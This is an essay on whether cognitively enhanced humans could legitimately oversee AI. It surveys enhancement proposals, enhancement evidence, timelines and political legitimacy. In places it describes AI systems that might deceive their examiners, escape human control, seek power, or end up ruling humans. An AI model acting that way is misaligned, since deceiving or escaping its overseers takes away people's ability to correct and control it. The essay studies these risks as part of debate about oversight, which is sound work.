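# Whether cognitively enhanced humans could legitimately oversee AI on behalf of everyone

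## What is being proposed, and what would make it legitimate?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining what AI systems do and having the power to approve, correct or stop them. Engineers, company managers and government officials do this today, but only so far as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Many people who study AI expect this distinction to become harder to make. If a system is much more capable than its examiners, they may be unable to follow its plans, find errors in its work or notice when it deceives them.

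Some writers on AI would respond by making the humans more capable. Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. The changes at issue here are far larger than the effect of a strong cup of coffee, which arguably also meets that definition. Their advocates speak of human intelligence amplification, meaning a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an average person who gained 45 points would score higher than about 99.9% of people. Someone who started near the top would end up beyond the range the tests can measure. The routes that advocates have in mind are changing genes, in embryos or perhaps in adults; brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals to it; and merging with AI,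 which means joining a person's thinking to an AI system so closely that the two work as one agent.

Most of these advocates are trying to solve a technical problem, but if they succeeded, a small group of people (the enhanced) would understand the most powerful machines far better than everyone else (the unenhanced). The technical proposals mostly don't address the political question of how much say, if any, the enhanced should then have over how everyone lives with AI.

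### Better researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have made the best-known case for enhancement as a response to AI. They focus on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose goals stay compatible with human interests even when the systems become far more capable than people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the problem is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They worry most about poor judgement of ideas. They think human researchers have not reached the level at which believing that one has a solution is good evidence of having one. They compare the field to alchemy, where someone who felt a great insight into turning lead into gold could not tell that feeling from knowledge of how to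 do it.

Many AI researchers hope to hand the alignment problem to AI systems instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They add that nobody has a set of correct answers to train such a system on, and that nobody could check whether its alignment proposals were safe.

They prefer enhanced humans on both counts, because humans come "pre-aligned". A modestly more intelligent person would still have a human brain and human emotions, and the smartest people alive share the basic social motives of everyone else. The proposal concerns people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. The main hope is that such people might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they will not. The proposal also cites Einstein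 as evidence that a mind can reach a correct theory from very few observations. This matters to its proponents because they believe the first failed attempt at superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans, would kill everyone and leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

The plan would require first stopping development of the most advanced AI, because enhanced researchers might need decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe that such researchers could win a race against AI companies. They are unsure whether enhancement would work, and they present it as the most promising of several options that deserve money. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page for biologists and funders, mentions a further use outside technical research. Even if enhanced people failed at alignment, they might be better than anyone is now at designing treaties, government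 policies, professional rules and social norms.

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that any group tasked with creating superintelligence might serve its own ends, and they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They expect to contain this danger by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. But they do not describe the institution. This is a large gap because so much of their confidence depends on the institution, and it leaves most of the political questions unanswered.

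In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works full time on human intelligence amplification, expects that a world with many more very intelligent people would be less likely to destroy itself with AI. One argument is the reversal test, which comes from the philosophical literature on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so an increase would probably help. Benson-Tilsen does not offer this as a proof, and leans more on the claim that a good outcome is a narrow target and takes more understanding to hit than a bad one. Cutting a patient open takes only a knife, for example, but doing it in a way that helps requires knowing where to cut and how to care for the wound.

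Two of Benson-Tilsen's other arguments concern power more directly. The first is that a richer and cleverer society can be expected to build better institutions for watching AI research and to negotiate better treaties. The second, which Benson-Tilsen half-jokingly calls "proof by intimidation", is that AI developers would struggle to keep up their morale if a great many people who were obviously more intelligent and better informed than today's developers nearly all said the work was too dangerous. In this second case, enhanced people would hold no office, and their influence would depend on how seriously others took their warnings.

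The obvious objection is that some people with amplified intelligence would build dangerous AI themselves. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as valid, but answers that if a society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, it needs more brainpower to fix that problem too. This answer is too easy because it could be given to almost any objection. Any harm that clever people do can be treated as a problem for even cleverer people to solve. Benson-Tilsen is more convincing in adding that amplification should be widely available, because a minority with sole access might escape society's rules or drift away from its morals.

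In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a civilisation facing dangerous AI must be able to make new levels of AI capability safe, assess the risks accurately, and hold back while the risks are too high. "Enhanced human labor" is one possible source of all three abilities. It could come from biological interventions, brain-computer interfaces, or whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith is drawn to the idea because such workers would inherit human motivations by default.

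Carlsmith is more doubtful about the value of this inheritance. The usual argument for expecting a very capable AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and that applies to agents with human goals too. Carlsmith suggests that people are comfortable around other people largely because society limits what any one person can do. There is no historical record of humans routinely turning down real chances to take over that were likely to succeed. Carlsmith also notes that using enhanced labour raises "serious ethical and political questions" about the treatment of the enhanced and the consequences for everyone else, but sets them aside.

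### Closer union with machines

Another group of proposals would merge humans with AI, for fear that humans will otherwise fall behind. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claims that this process has already begun, since phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think. He says superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put both on one team whose members all care about each other's welfare. Altman asks for worldwide coordination but does not say who would do the coordinating.

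OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026 that it was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a company that aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), brain-computer interfaces will give people a more natural way to interact with AI, and Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, which draws on a meeting with the other founders, reports that the round raised $252 million and that the other investors included Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell. OpenAI's share is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

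The technology is at an early stage. Existing implants place electrodes next to neurons, which gives a clear signal from a small area but can damage tissue. Merge Labs wants to combine ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain, with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. The founders told Core Memory that they would start with medical trials. They have not said how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take many years. He is pursuing it because he thinks people will need such a device to understand and imagine more once very capable AI exists. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, wants as many people as possible to be able to use it. The founders present the device as a better way to use AI, and neither they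 nor OpenAI mention using it to supervise AI.

Elon Musk has made a similar case for Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016 to build brain implants. In *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk told Axios that merging would meet the "existential threat" of AI and keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence. In *Elon Musk: Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, an August 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk argued that humans communicate too slowly, averaging less than one bit per second over a day. To an AI that can exchange trillions of bits per second, Musk said, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to let humans communicate with AI faster. Asked what use humans would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggested that they might serve as a "source of will". In Musk's account, the primitive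 parts of the brain produce desires, the cortex works out how to satisfy them, and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two.

This account of who would be in charge is hopeful, and whether it holds up depends on how merging affects the person's own control. It is also far from what present devices can do. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who received an implant in January 2024 that lets him move a computer cursor by thinking. The implant restores an ability he lost to paralysis, but it does not make him better at judging arguments, which an overseer would need.

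Some advocates regard merging with AI as a private choice. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, believes that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the changes AI will bring. He calls the merge an intensely personal matter and doubts that any government is the final authority on it. Even if Ball is right, a person's freedom to alter their own mind does not give them a right to make decisions for people who have not altered theirs. The critic Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, doubts that most people would get the choice, and expects the very rich to keep the technology for themselves.

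The newest version comes from Vie McCoy, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in December 2026 to work on what McCoy calls coevolution. In a statement quoted by the blogger Joe Huffman in *Coevolution* (2026), McCoy predicts that on the present course machines will rule over humans, perhaps kindly, much as keepers run a zoo. McCoy wants companies to slow down, and wants people to use neurotechnology to become smarter before deciding whether to let AI systems improve themselves. Huffman is sceptical that anyone could make and enforce rules to keep such a project on course. Another difficulty is who counts as "we", a word McCoy uses throughout. Everyone could decide if everyone became smarter first, but if only some people did, they would be best placed to decide and the rest would have to live with the decision.

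Some people support the alternative that McCoy fears. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who saw permanent rule by AI as unavoidable once superintelligence exists, and as much better than extinction. Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco count rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. Enhancement appeals as a way to keep humans in charge instead, but it leaves open which humans would be in charge.

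### Researcher, adviser, veto holder, commander

No one discussed above proposes that enhanced people govern. Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith want better research, Benson-Tilsen wants more good ideas and more persuasive warnings, and the founders of Merge Labs want a product. But the same abilities would suit a person for jobs with very different amounts of power, and a justification for one job may not apply to another. A simple way to compare these jobs is to ask what unenhanced people can still do after enhanced people have reached a conclusion.

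A researcher studies AI systems and proposes ways to make them safe, and other people remain free to test the proposals, ignore them or pay for rival work. This role needs little justification beyond what any scientist owes to the subjects and neighbours of an experiment. However, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares implies, although they do not draw this out, that if unenhanced people cannot check an alignment proposal from an AI, they may be equally unable to check one from a person who thinks far ahead of them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a researcher with human motives deserves more trust than a machine. Perhaps so, but that is a reason to believe the researcher, and whoever decides whether to build the system is not bound by the researcher's view.

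An adviser recommends a course of action to decision-makers, who are formally free to refuse, delay or ask someone else. In practice, a minister who cannot assess the advice and would be blamed for ignoring it will usually follow it. Benson-Tilsen's proof by intimidation works through this kind of pressure. So advisers, unlike researchers, owe the public honesty about how sure they are, disclosure of their own interests, and some explanation of their reasons that the minister can use. The minister still makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

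With a veto, the enhanced can stop an AI system and nobody can overrule them. This is the first of the jobs that amounts to full oversight, since researchers and advisers can examine AI systems but cannot stop them. Veto holders cannot order anyone to build anything, but they can still harm people by, for example, blocking a system that would have found a treatment for someone's illness. A veto also has little effect unless a government will use force against those who ignore it. And by rejecting every plan until they get one they like, veto holders can in effect choose the plan. They therefore need to show why their decision should bind people who disagree with it, including those who understand the risk and would accept it.

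A commander decides which systems get built, for what purposes, and what instructions they receive. If AI systems do a large share of a society's work, command over them extends to its economy, police and army. Whoever held this power would need at least as much justification as a government does, and probably more, because governments now depend on the cooperation of millions of people who can refuse, while a commander of capable machines might not need that cooperation. Carlsmith's doubt about human motives applies most strongly here, because the limits that make ordinary people safe to live with would no longer apply to the people in command.

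### What legitimacy requires

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use political power. A legitimate authority may make decisions that bind people who disagree with them, and may enforce those decisions within limits. Many philosophers add that people have a duty to obey such an authority, or at least not to obstruct it. The right can cover only some kinds of decisions. A traffic court may fine a driver for speeding but may not annul the driver's marriage. Similarly, a body could have the right to stop dangerous AI projects without having the right to decide anything else.

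Power over AI becomes political when a decision covers every company and every country, applies to people who never agreed to it, and needs police or customs officers to enforce it. A company that cancels its own model is making a business decision, and nobody asks whether it has the right to rule. Oversight of the most capable systems would have to be political in this sense to work, because a ban that bound only those who agreed to it would leave the dangerous projects running.

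People often confuse legitimacy with competence. An experienced smuggler in an airport queue may know far better than the customs officer which suitcase to open, but only the officer has the authority to open it, because the officer holds an office that the law created and can take away. Skill is a good reason to give someone an office, and gross incompetence may be a reason to take it away, but being skilled does not mean that a person already holds the office.

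Legitimacy is also separate from good results. If a group of officers seized a government during an epidemic and ended the epidemic sooner than the elected ministers would have, people might be glad of the result and still deny that the officers had any right to seize power. Philosophers disagree about what gives a government its right to rule. Some hold that it is, at bottom, that the government can be relied on to protect people's interests better than the alternatives would. Others think that how rulers gain and use power matters whatever the results. The definition does not settle that dispute, and neither does a single good decision, since a usurper can make one by luck.

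Legitimacy is also different from public acceptance. Social scientists sometimes use the word to mean only that people regard a government as rightful. That acceptance matters because a government without it must rely on fear. But people can accept a ruler because they know too little or see no way out. Enhanced people might also be unusually good at winning others over, which would make acceptance weaker evidence of legitimacy in their case than in most. Conversely, a court can have the right to give a judgment that most of the public hates.

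Acting "on behalf of everyone" also requires more than meaning well towards humanity. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger acts for the stranger's benefit, but a lawyer who signs a settlement acts in the client's name, and can do so only because the client gave the instruction and can withdraw it. Well-meaning overseers are in the doctor's position. They would need something closer to the lawyer's, with some form of authorisation from the people they act for and some way for those people to hold them to account. This is difficult to achieve for some eight billion people who share no government, since a panel appointed by one country could at most claim to speak for that country. People also want opposite things. A patient with an incurable disease may want AI research to go as fast as it can while the patient's neighbour wants it to stop, and no overseer can give both what they want.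 Acting for both must therefore mean something other than doing what each would choose, such as deciding by a procedure that both have reason to accept.

### A panel of fifty

Suppose that 50 enhanced people form a panel with a say over whether companies and governments may train and use the most capable AI systems. Suppose also that their enhancement worked and that they judge AI systems better than anyone else can. A company asks to train a new system that it expects to find treatments for several common diseases. The panel studies the plan and estimates a 2% chance that the system would escape human control.

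If the panel only advises, it publishes the estimate with its reasons and recommends refusal. A regulator whose members are unenhanced then decides, and may approve the plan anyway. If the panel has a veto, its refusal blocks the plan. The company can submit a different one, but the panel cannot make it do so. If the panel commands, it doesn't wait for an application. It decides that a system will be trained, chooses who will train it, decides which diseases come first, and gives the finished system its orders.

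The panel may well know better than anyone whether the risk of disaster is 2%. But equally intelligent people disagree about how many cures would be worth that risk. The advisory panel leaves that question to the regulator. The veto panel answers it for everyone whenever it refuses a plan or lets one through, and the commanding panel does so in every choice it makes. How much power this gives them depends on who selects the 50 members, how long they serve, and whether anyone can remove them, which all three versions leave open. For example, a veto that lapses after five years unless the public renews it gives a panel much less power than a veto for life.

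## Would enhancement produce better overseers?

The example of the panel assumed that its members' enhancement had worked, but nobody has yet raised a healthy person's intelligence by anything like 30 IQ points. Every argument for giving enhanced people power over AI also assumes that they would oversee it better than other people could. That depends on how large the gains are, how soon they could arrive, and how people use their greater ability, since a clever overseer can still be biased or serve the wrong ends.

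### The size of the gains

Studies of enhancement usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the advocates' target of 30 to 50 points is a gain of about 2 to 3.3 standard deviations.

Drugs fall far short of this. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a stimulant with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate, the attention-deficit drug sold as Ritalin, raised performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with the largest gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no effect. Another meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, found an effect of 0.10 for modafinil.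 If the methylphenidate effect carried over fully to IQ tests, it would add about three points while the drug lasted. That estimate is generous, because most of the trials used short tests of memory and attention.

The drugs may make people worse at harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo in separate double-blind sessions. Participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a person needs a method. On the drugs, participants worked longer and moved more items in and out, but they gained less from each move and finished with slightly less valuable knapsacks. Their chance of finding the best answer stayed at about half. Bowman and colleagues attribute the loss in value to more random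 choices. The loss was largest among people who had gained the most per move on the placebo, and they tended to drop below average on the drugs.

For *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used brain scans from a study of 11,875 American children and then gave methylphenidate, a stimulant, to five healthy adults. Stimulants changed the connections among brain regions linked to wakefulness and reward, much as a longer night's sleep does, but did not change the attention networks. They were associated with better grades and test scores only in children who had attention deficit disorder or slept too little. This comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But Kay and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which strong performers did no better on stimulants, or did worse,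 yet believed they had improved. An overseer with such false confidence would be more dangerous than one who had not taken the drug.

Electrical stimulation of the brain through the scalp has effects of a similar size. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials in which participants did mental training with either a real or a fake current. The real current added 0.19 standard deviations to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. The benefit was clear on tasks people had practised. On other working-memory tasks it was smaller and could have been due to chance, but there were too few trials to show that the two results differ.

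*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports a double-blind experiment on 72 young adults that applied a randomly varying current during five days of arithmetic practice. Stimulating the front of the brain made people faster at problems that required calculation. It mainly helped those with weak connections between the frontal and parietal regions, who would otherwise have learned more slowly. The stimulant studies show a similar pattern. Panel members chosen because they already reason exceptionally well should therefore expect to gain less than average, and perhaps nothing.

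Embryo selection aims at general ability, and its effect would last for life, but the figures for it are projections. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation usually have several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain follows from a short formula:

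gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × r × 0.71 × k

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ after removing the influence of family background. The factor of 0.71 accounts for embryos from the same parents differing less than unrelated people do. The last term, k, is how far above the batch average the best embryo is expected to be, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, k is 1.54.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a genetics blogger, uses sibling studies to estimate that a polygenic score could explain at most 14% of IQ differences, a correlation of about 0.37. In a simulation of 100,000 families using that limit, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained 6 IQ points. The score available in 2022 explained only 4.9%, which by the same reasoning gives a gain of between 3 and 4 points. For comparison, a person who takes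 an IQ test twice in a month typically gets results 8 points apart. An older analysis, *Embryo selection*, put the maximum gain at 9 points and the gain from the best polygenic score available in 2016 at about 3. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* calls such predictions extremely uncertain and mentions a gain of "perhaps a few IQ points".

Prediction has improved since 2022. The developers of one commercial score report results among siblings that are close to the 14% limit. If one also corrects for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, the formula gives about 7 points. The developers have not published their full method, so outsiders cannot check the score. Nobody has checked the projections against adults either, because the first child selected this way was born in 2020.

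Scores also work better for some populations than for others. In a magazine article from UC Davis, Emily Merchant notes that the leading score for years of education explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. The newer commercial score for cognitive ability varies less across populations, but it is still about a third weaker among African American children and two fifths weaker among East Asian American children. A panel produced this way would draw its members most easily from families of European descent, which would weaken its claim to act for everyone.

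Screening more embryos adds little, since by the formula it takes about a thousand embryos to double the gain from ten. Benson-Tilsen therefore hopes for a stronger method, in which laboratories would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, with repeated editing or selection before any child is conceived. No trial has measured a cognitive gain from gene editing in people. Each variant contributes so little that editing one or two would do almost nothing, and a gain of 45 points would need a great many accurate edits.

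There also seems to be no published measurement of how much a brain-computer interface improves a healthy person's reasoning. Emma Gordon and Anil Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, discuss enhancement as a promising future use of a technology now used mainly in medicine. Existing devices improve input and output. Musk may be right that people communicate too slowly, but with a faster connection an overseer would only receive a flawed safety argument sooner, and would still have to find the flaw.

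Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns this worry into a formal model. In this model, the brain has a fixed processing capacity, H, while engineers can enlarge the attached machine without limit. The flow of information between the two cannot exceed H, because the brain has to process its end of the exchange. Any task that requires the person's own brain therefore has a ceiling that depends only on H, however good the machine is. AI has no such ceiling in the model and eventually exceeds the human one. Kitamura is concerned with whether implant users can give genuine consent, but the argument also applies to oversight if the overseer's own brain has to do the judging. Kitamura deduces the result from assumptions and offers no experimental evidence, and a better interface might let people use their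 existing capacity more efficiently than the model allows.

The methods that currently work on adults improve performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation at best, mostly in memory, attention and speed. The methods that might raise general reasoning ability work on embryos, so it would be many years before the people they enhanced were old enough to oversee AI.

### Twenty years of growing up

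A child conceived early in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047. If the parents had picked the best of ten embryos, the child might have gained 6 or 7 IQ points, far less than the proposals call for. Stronger genetic methods do not exist yet, but Benson-Tilsen guesses that they could be technically possible within 5 to 10 years if someone spent $200 million to $1 billion on them. The first children would then turn 20 between about 2052 and 2057, not counting any training in AI. Cautious regulators might also want to see a generation with small changes reach adulthood in good health before they allowed large ones, which would add another two decades. According to Live Science (2026), the United Kingdom, Germany and France ban even the weaker method, polygenic embryo selection, although loopholes remain.

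Forecasts for AI are much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child conceived in 2027 would be two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, when the child would be 12. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

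The forecasts are short partly because of results in mathematics, the field where exceptional human intelligence has been easiest to recognise. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In December 2026 another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people a step or two beyond von Neumann. AI systems already settle problems that the best mathematicians could not, and they would have had more than 20 further years to improve by the time such people were adults.

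An overseer can sometimes check an AI's work without being able to do it, though. The main topological result comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people can accept the result even if they couldn't have discovered it. If all of an AI system's work came with such proofs, ordinary people with the right software might be able to oversee it. But no such check exists for whether a system will behave well once it has more power, or whether its plan for a new drug has a hidden purpose. Judgement matters most in these cases, so better human judges would still be worth having if enhancement produced them in time.

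One reply to the problem of time is to halt AI development until enhanced people are ready, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. If the halt held, the forecasts would no longer matter. But it would have to last for 20 or 30 years, and only unenhanced people would be available to enforce it. They would in effect hold a worldwide veto over advanced AI, which is the job that enhanced people are supposed to be needed for. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that a ban is easier to run than a system of approvals, because inspectors can look for enormous data centres without understanding what the computers in them would do. Enhanced people would then be needed to decide when and how the halt should end. Even so, the hardest political task, enforcing the halt, would come first and fall to unenhanced people.

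The other reply is that methods for adults may arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen says that brain implants and signalling molecules, chemicals that would change how brain cells behave, could in theory be much faster than waiting for children to grow up. That is possible, but nothing measured in adults so far points to gains of the necessary size. Benson-Tilsen also doubts forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon, and thinks there is a substantial chance that even genetic enhancement will be in time.

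Speed is a further difficulty, which Benson-Tilsen has set out more fully than most critics. As an exercise in self-doubt, Benson-Tilsen listed many ways amplification might make an AI disaster more likely. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of them, but found that some gave "real pause". The list assumes that amplification is open to everyone, since restricting it seems to Benson-Tilsen impractical and ethically fraught. The people who build AI would then become smarter along with the people who oversee it, and several items on the list are reasons to think the builders would gain more.

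Research into entirely new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so greater intelligence would speed it up a great deal. It is also hard to regulate, because people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. Large training runs are easier to detect, but the money and status they offer attract talented people. Making and enforcing laws depends less on brilliant ideas, so it would speed up less, and past some point regulators might lose their hold on AI research altogether. Alignment research would benefit, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that it makes poor use of added brainpower, because it is hard to divide among many people and one result less often leads to the next. Even if alignment and the rest of AI research sped up equally, a society already losing the race between them would lose it sooner.

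Another item on the list is a reply to the reversal test, the argument from the philosophy of enhancement that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. Laws and institutions have adapted to people's present abilities. A rapid change could break them even if there was nothing special about the old level, just as a city's traffic rules might fail if half the cars suddenly became three times as fast. This suggests that overseers might face their hardest years just as the first enhanced people come of age, though it doesn't show that more intelligence would be bad in the long run.

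### Better informed and more biased

Even if the gains were large and came in time, the overseers would still have to weigh evidence fairly, and research on political reasoning gives some cause for doubt. Much of it comes up in a dispute about epistocracy, rule by those who know more or extra political power for them. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, the philosopher Adam Gibbons reviews the experiments that critics of epistocracy rely on and argues that they read too much into them.

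The best-known studies are by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They gave participants a 17-question quiz on political facts and split them at the median score. The better-informed half more often chose to read arguments for their own side and spent more time and effort attacking arguments for the other. Their opinions also moved further apart. Other researchers found that people who knew more about current events were more prone to biased reasoning about opinion polls, and an Italian study found something similar for news stories. The critics conclude that epistocracy would hand power to people who use their knowledge to defend what they already believe.

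The same thing could easily happen on a panel. Someone who had spent years warning that AI will kill everyone might look much harder for flaws in a company's evidence that its system is safe than in a colleague's evidence that it is not. Someone who had spent those years building AI might do the opposite. Higher intelligence would make both better at finding the flaws they were looking for.

Gibbons replies that the quizzes asked easy questions, such as what share of Congress it takes to override a president's veto. People who can answer them are not the experts an epistocrat would put on, say, a council with power to block harmful laws. There is also some evidence that the very best informed resist party loyalty better than the moderately informed. But Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown that real experts reason more fairly.

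Knowledge may also not be the cause of the bias. People who care intensely about politics tend to learn more about it and to defend their side. Taber and Lodge say uninformed people showed less bias because "they lack the motivation and ability to engage in attitude defense". They found no principled moderation among the less informed, whose views were about as extreme as everyone else's. On some issues, the difference in bias between informed and uninformed people disappeared. Gibbons adds that open-mindedness is not always a virtue, since a person who is right should not be moved by weak or misleading evidence.

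These replies succeed against the claim that knowledge makes people irrational, but they are less reassuring about enhancement, which neither Gibbons nor the experimenters discuss. The experiments sorted people by what they knew and did not measure intelligence, so they cannot show that more intelligent overseers would be more biased. But if bias requires both motivation and ability, as Taber and Lodge suggest, enhancement would increase the ability without changing the motivation. People who care enough about AI to have their brains altered because of it are probably already strongly motivated.

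As a remedy, Gibbons proposes selecting for fairness as well as knowledge. Examiners could test whether candidates change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and whether they can state an opponent's best case accurately. Gibbons thinks such tests would cost too much for millions of voters, but a panel of 50 would be small enough to test, which is an advantage of a small body. However, unenhanced examiners would have to design tests for candidates who could probably work out what each test was for and give the answer the examiners wanted.

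### Intelligence without wisdom

A broader objection is that enhancement would improve the abilities IQ tests measure but not the ones oversight needs most. Overseers have to notice which questions matter, doubt their own cleverness, understand people unlike themselves and know when to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) explains why this imbalance is likely. Biomedical enhancements improve particular traits rather than whole persons, so they involve trade-offs, and a gain in one trait may be worth little if another suffers or fails to keep up.

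Benson-Tilsen lists this objection among the dangers and illustrates it with a three-year-old. A child who suddenly gained an adult's strength could do terrible harm, but not much would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control. Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom, empathy and good judgement as parts of intelligence in principle, but in practice people can only increase what they can measure, and IQ is the part they can measure fairly easily.

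Everyday evidence also supports the objection. If IQ scores worldwide followed the standard curve, about 11 million people would score above 145, and the true figure is probably still in the millions. Hardly any of them work on the dangers of AI. If intelligence brought good judgement about what is important, we might expect more of them to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of these people will have other duties, or will have thought about the danger and concluded that it is small. But it is some evidence against the idea that raising IQ would by itself make people deal sensibly with AI.

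Benson-Tilsen's reply is tentative. It places wisdom in a group of rare abilities that humanity badly needs, along with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other minds and organising large groups well. Each requires high intelligence and high levels of other traits that nobody has properly identified. A higher IQ lets people with those traits achieve much more, while people who lack them can partly compensate, though inefficiently, by being very clever and working very hard. Amplification would therefore be valuable even if it raised only IQ, and more valuable if people also learned to measure wisdom and to raise children in a culture that encourages it.

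If this is right, the sensible plan is to find people who are already wise and make them more intelligent. That requires methods that work on adults, who have lived long enough to show their character, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be wise. The proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares to start with visibly altruistic people requires such methods too. So far, the methods that would let someone choose candidates by character have produced the smallest gains, while those that might produce large gains leave character to chance and upbringing.

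### Keeping the values of those they act for

Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to keep human motives, but Carlsmith doubts that human motives would be enough. Sceptics in online discussions argue that anyone who fears a machine because nobody can inspect its motives should be just as afraid of a person with an IQ of 300 and the usual desire for status. Defenders reply that an AI system may give kind answers because its training rewarded them, without caring about anyone, whereas most people do care about others to some degree, and a moderate change to the brain would not remove that. This reply is reasonable for a gain of 30 IQ points by a method that leaves the rest of the brain alone, but it gets weaker as the changes get larger.

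An intervention could also alter motives directly, because many genes affect more than one trait. The limited evidence on this is reassuring. The developers of the commercial score looked for unwanted side effects in more than 5,000 children of European descent, and found that higher scores were associated with fewer behavioural problems and better moods. However, these children were within the normal range of ability. Nobody has met a person 45 points above the top of that range, and Benson-Tilsen lists the unpredictability of such a person as a danger in its own right.

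Other items on the list concern who the enhanced would be and whom they would spend time with. There are good reasons to be cautious about the technology, so its first users may be the people most inclined to ignore those reasons. They might also form a close community with its own interests and outlook. A panel of 50 people who had all gone through the same rare procedure, and who found few others able to follow their conversation, could gradually lose touch with everyone else without intending to.

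The hardest case is a change of values that comes from thinking. Suppose that when the panel first met, its members agreed with most of the public that new medicines did not justify a 2% risk of losing control of an AI system. After ten years of study, they think the medicines do justify it. They may have understood something that other people have missed, or they may have come to care less about the people who would bear the risk. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, and the members themselves might not be able to.

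Freezing the overseers' values at the start would not solve this, because people sometimes change their values for the better. The first people in slaveholding societies to condemn slavery had moved far from their neighbours' values, and they were right. But they were trying to persuade their neighbours, and did not claim to act in their name. An overseer who reaches a new view about how much risk is worth taking can likewise argue for it. But an overseer who acts on that view before anyone else has accepted it is governing AI by their own values.

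## Does greater ability give anyone the right to decide for others?

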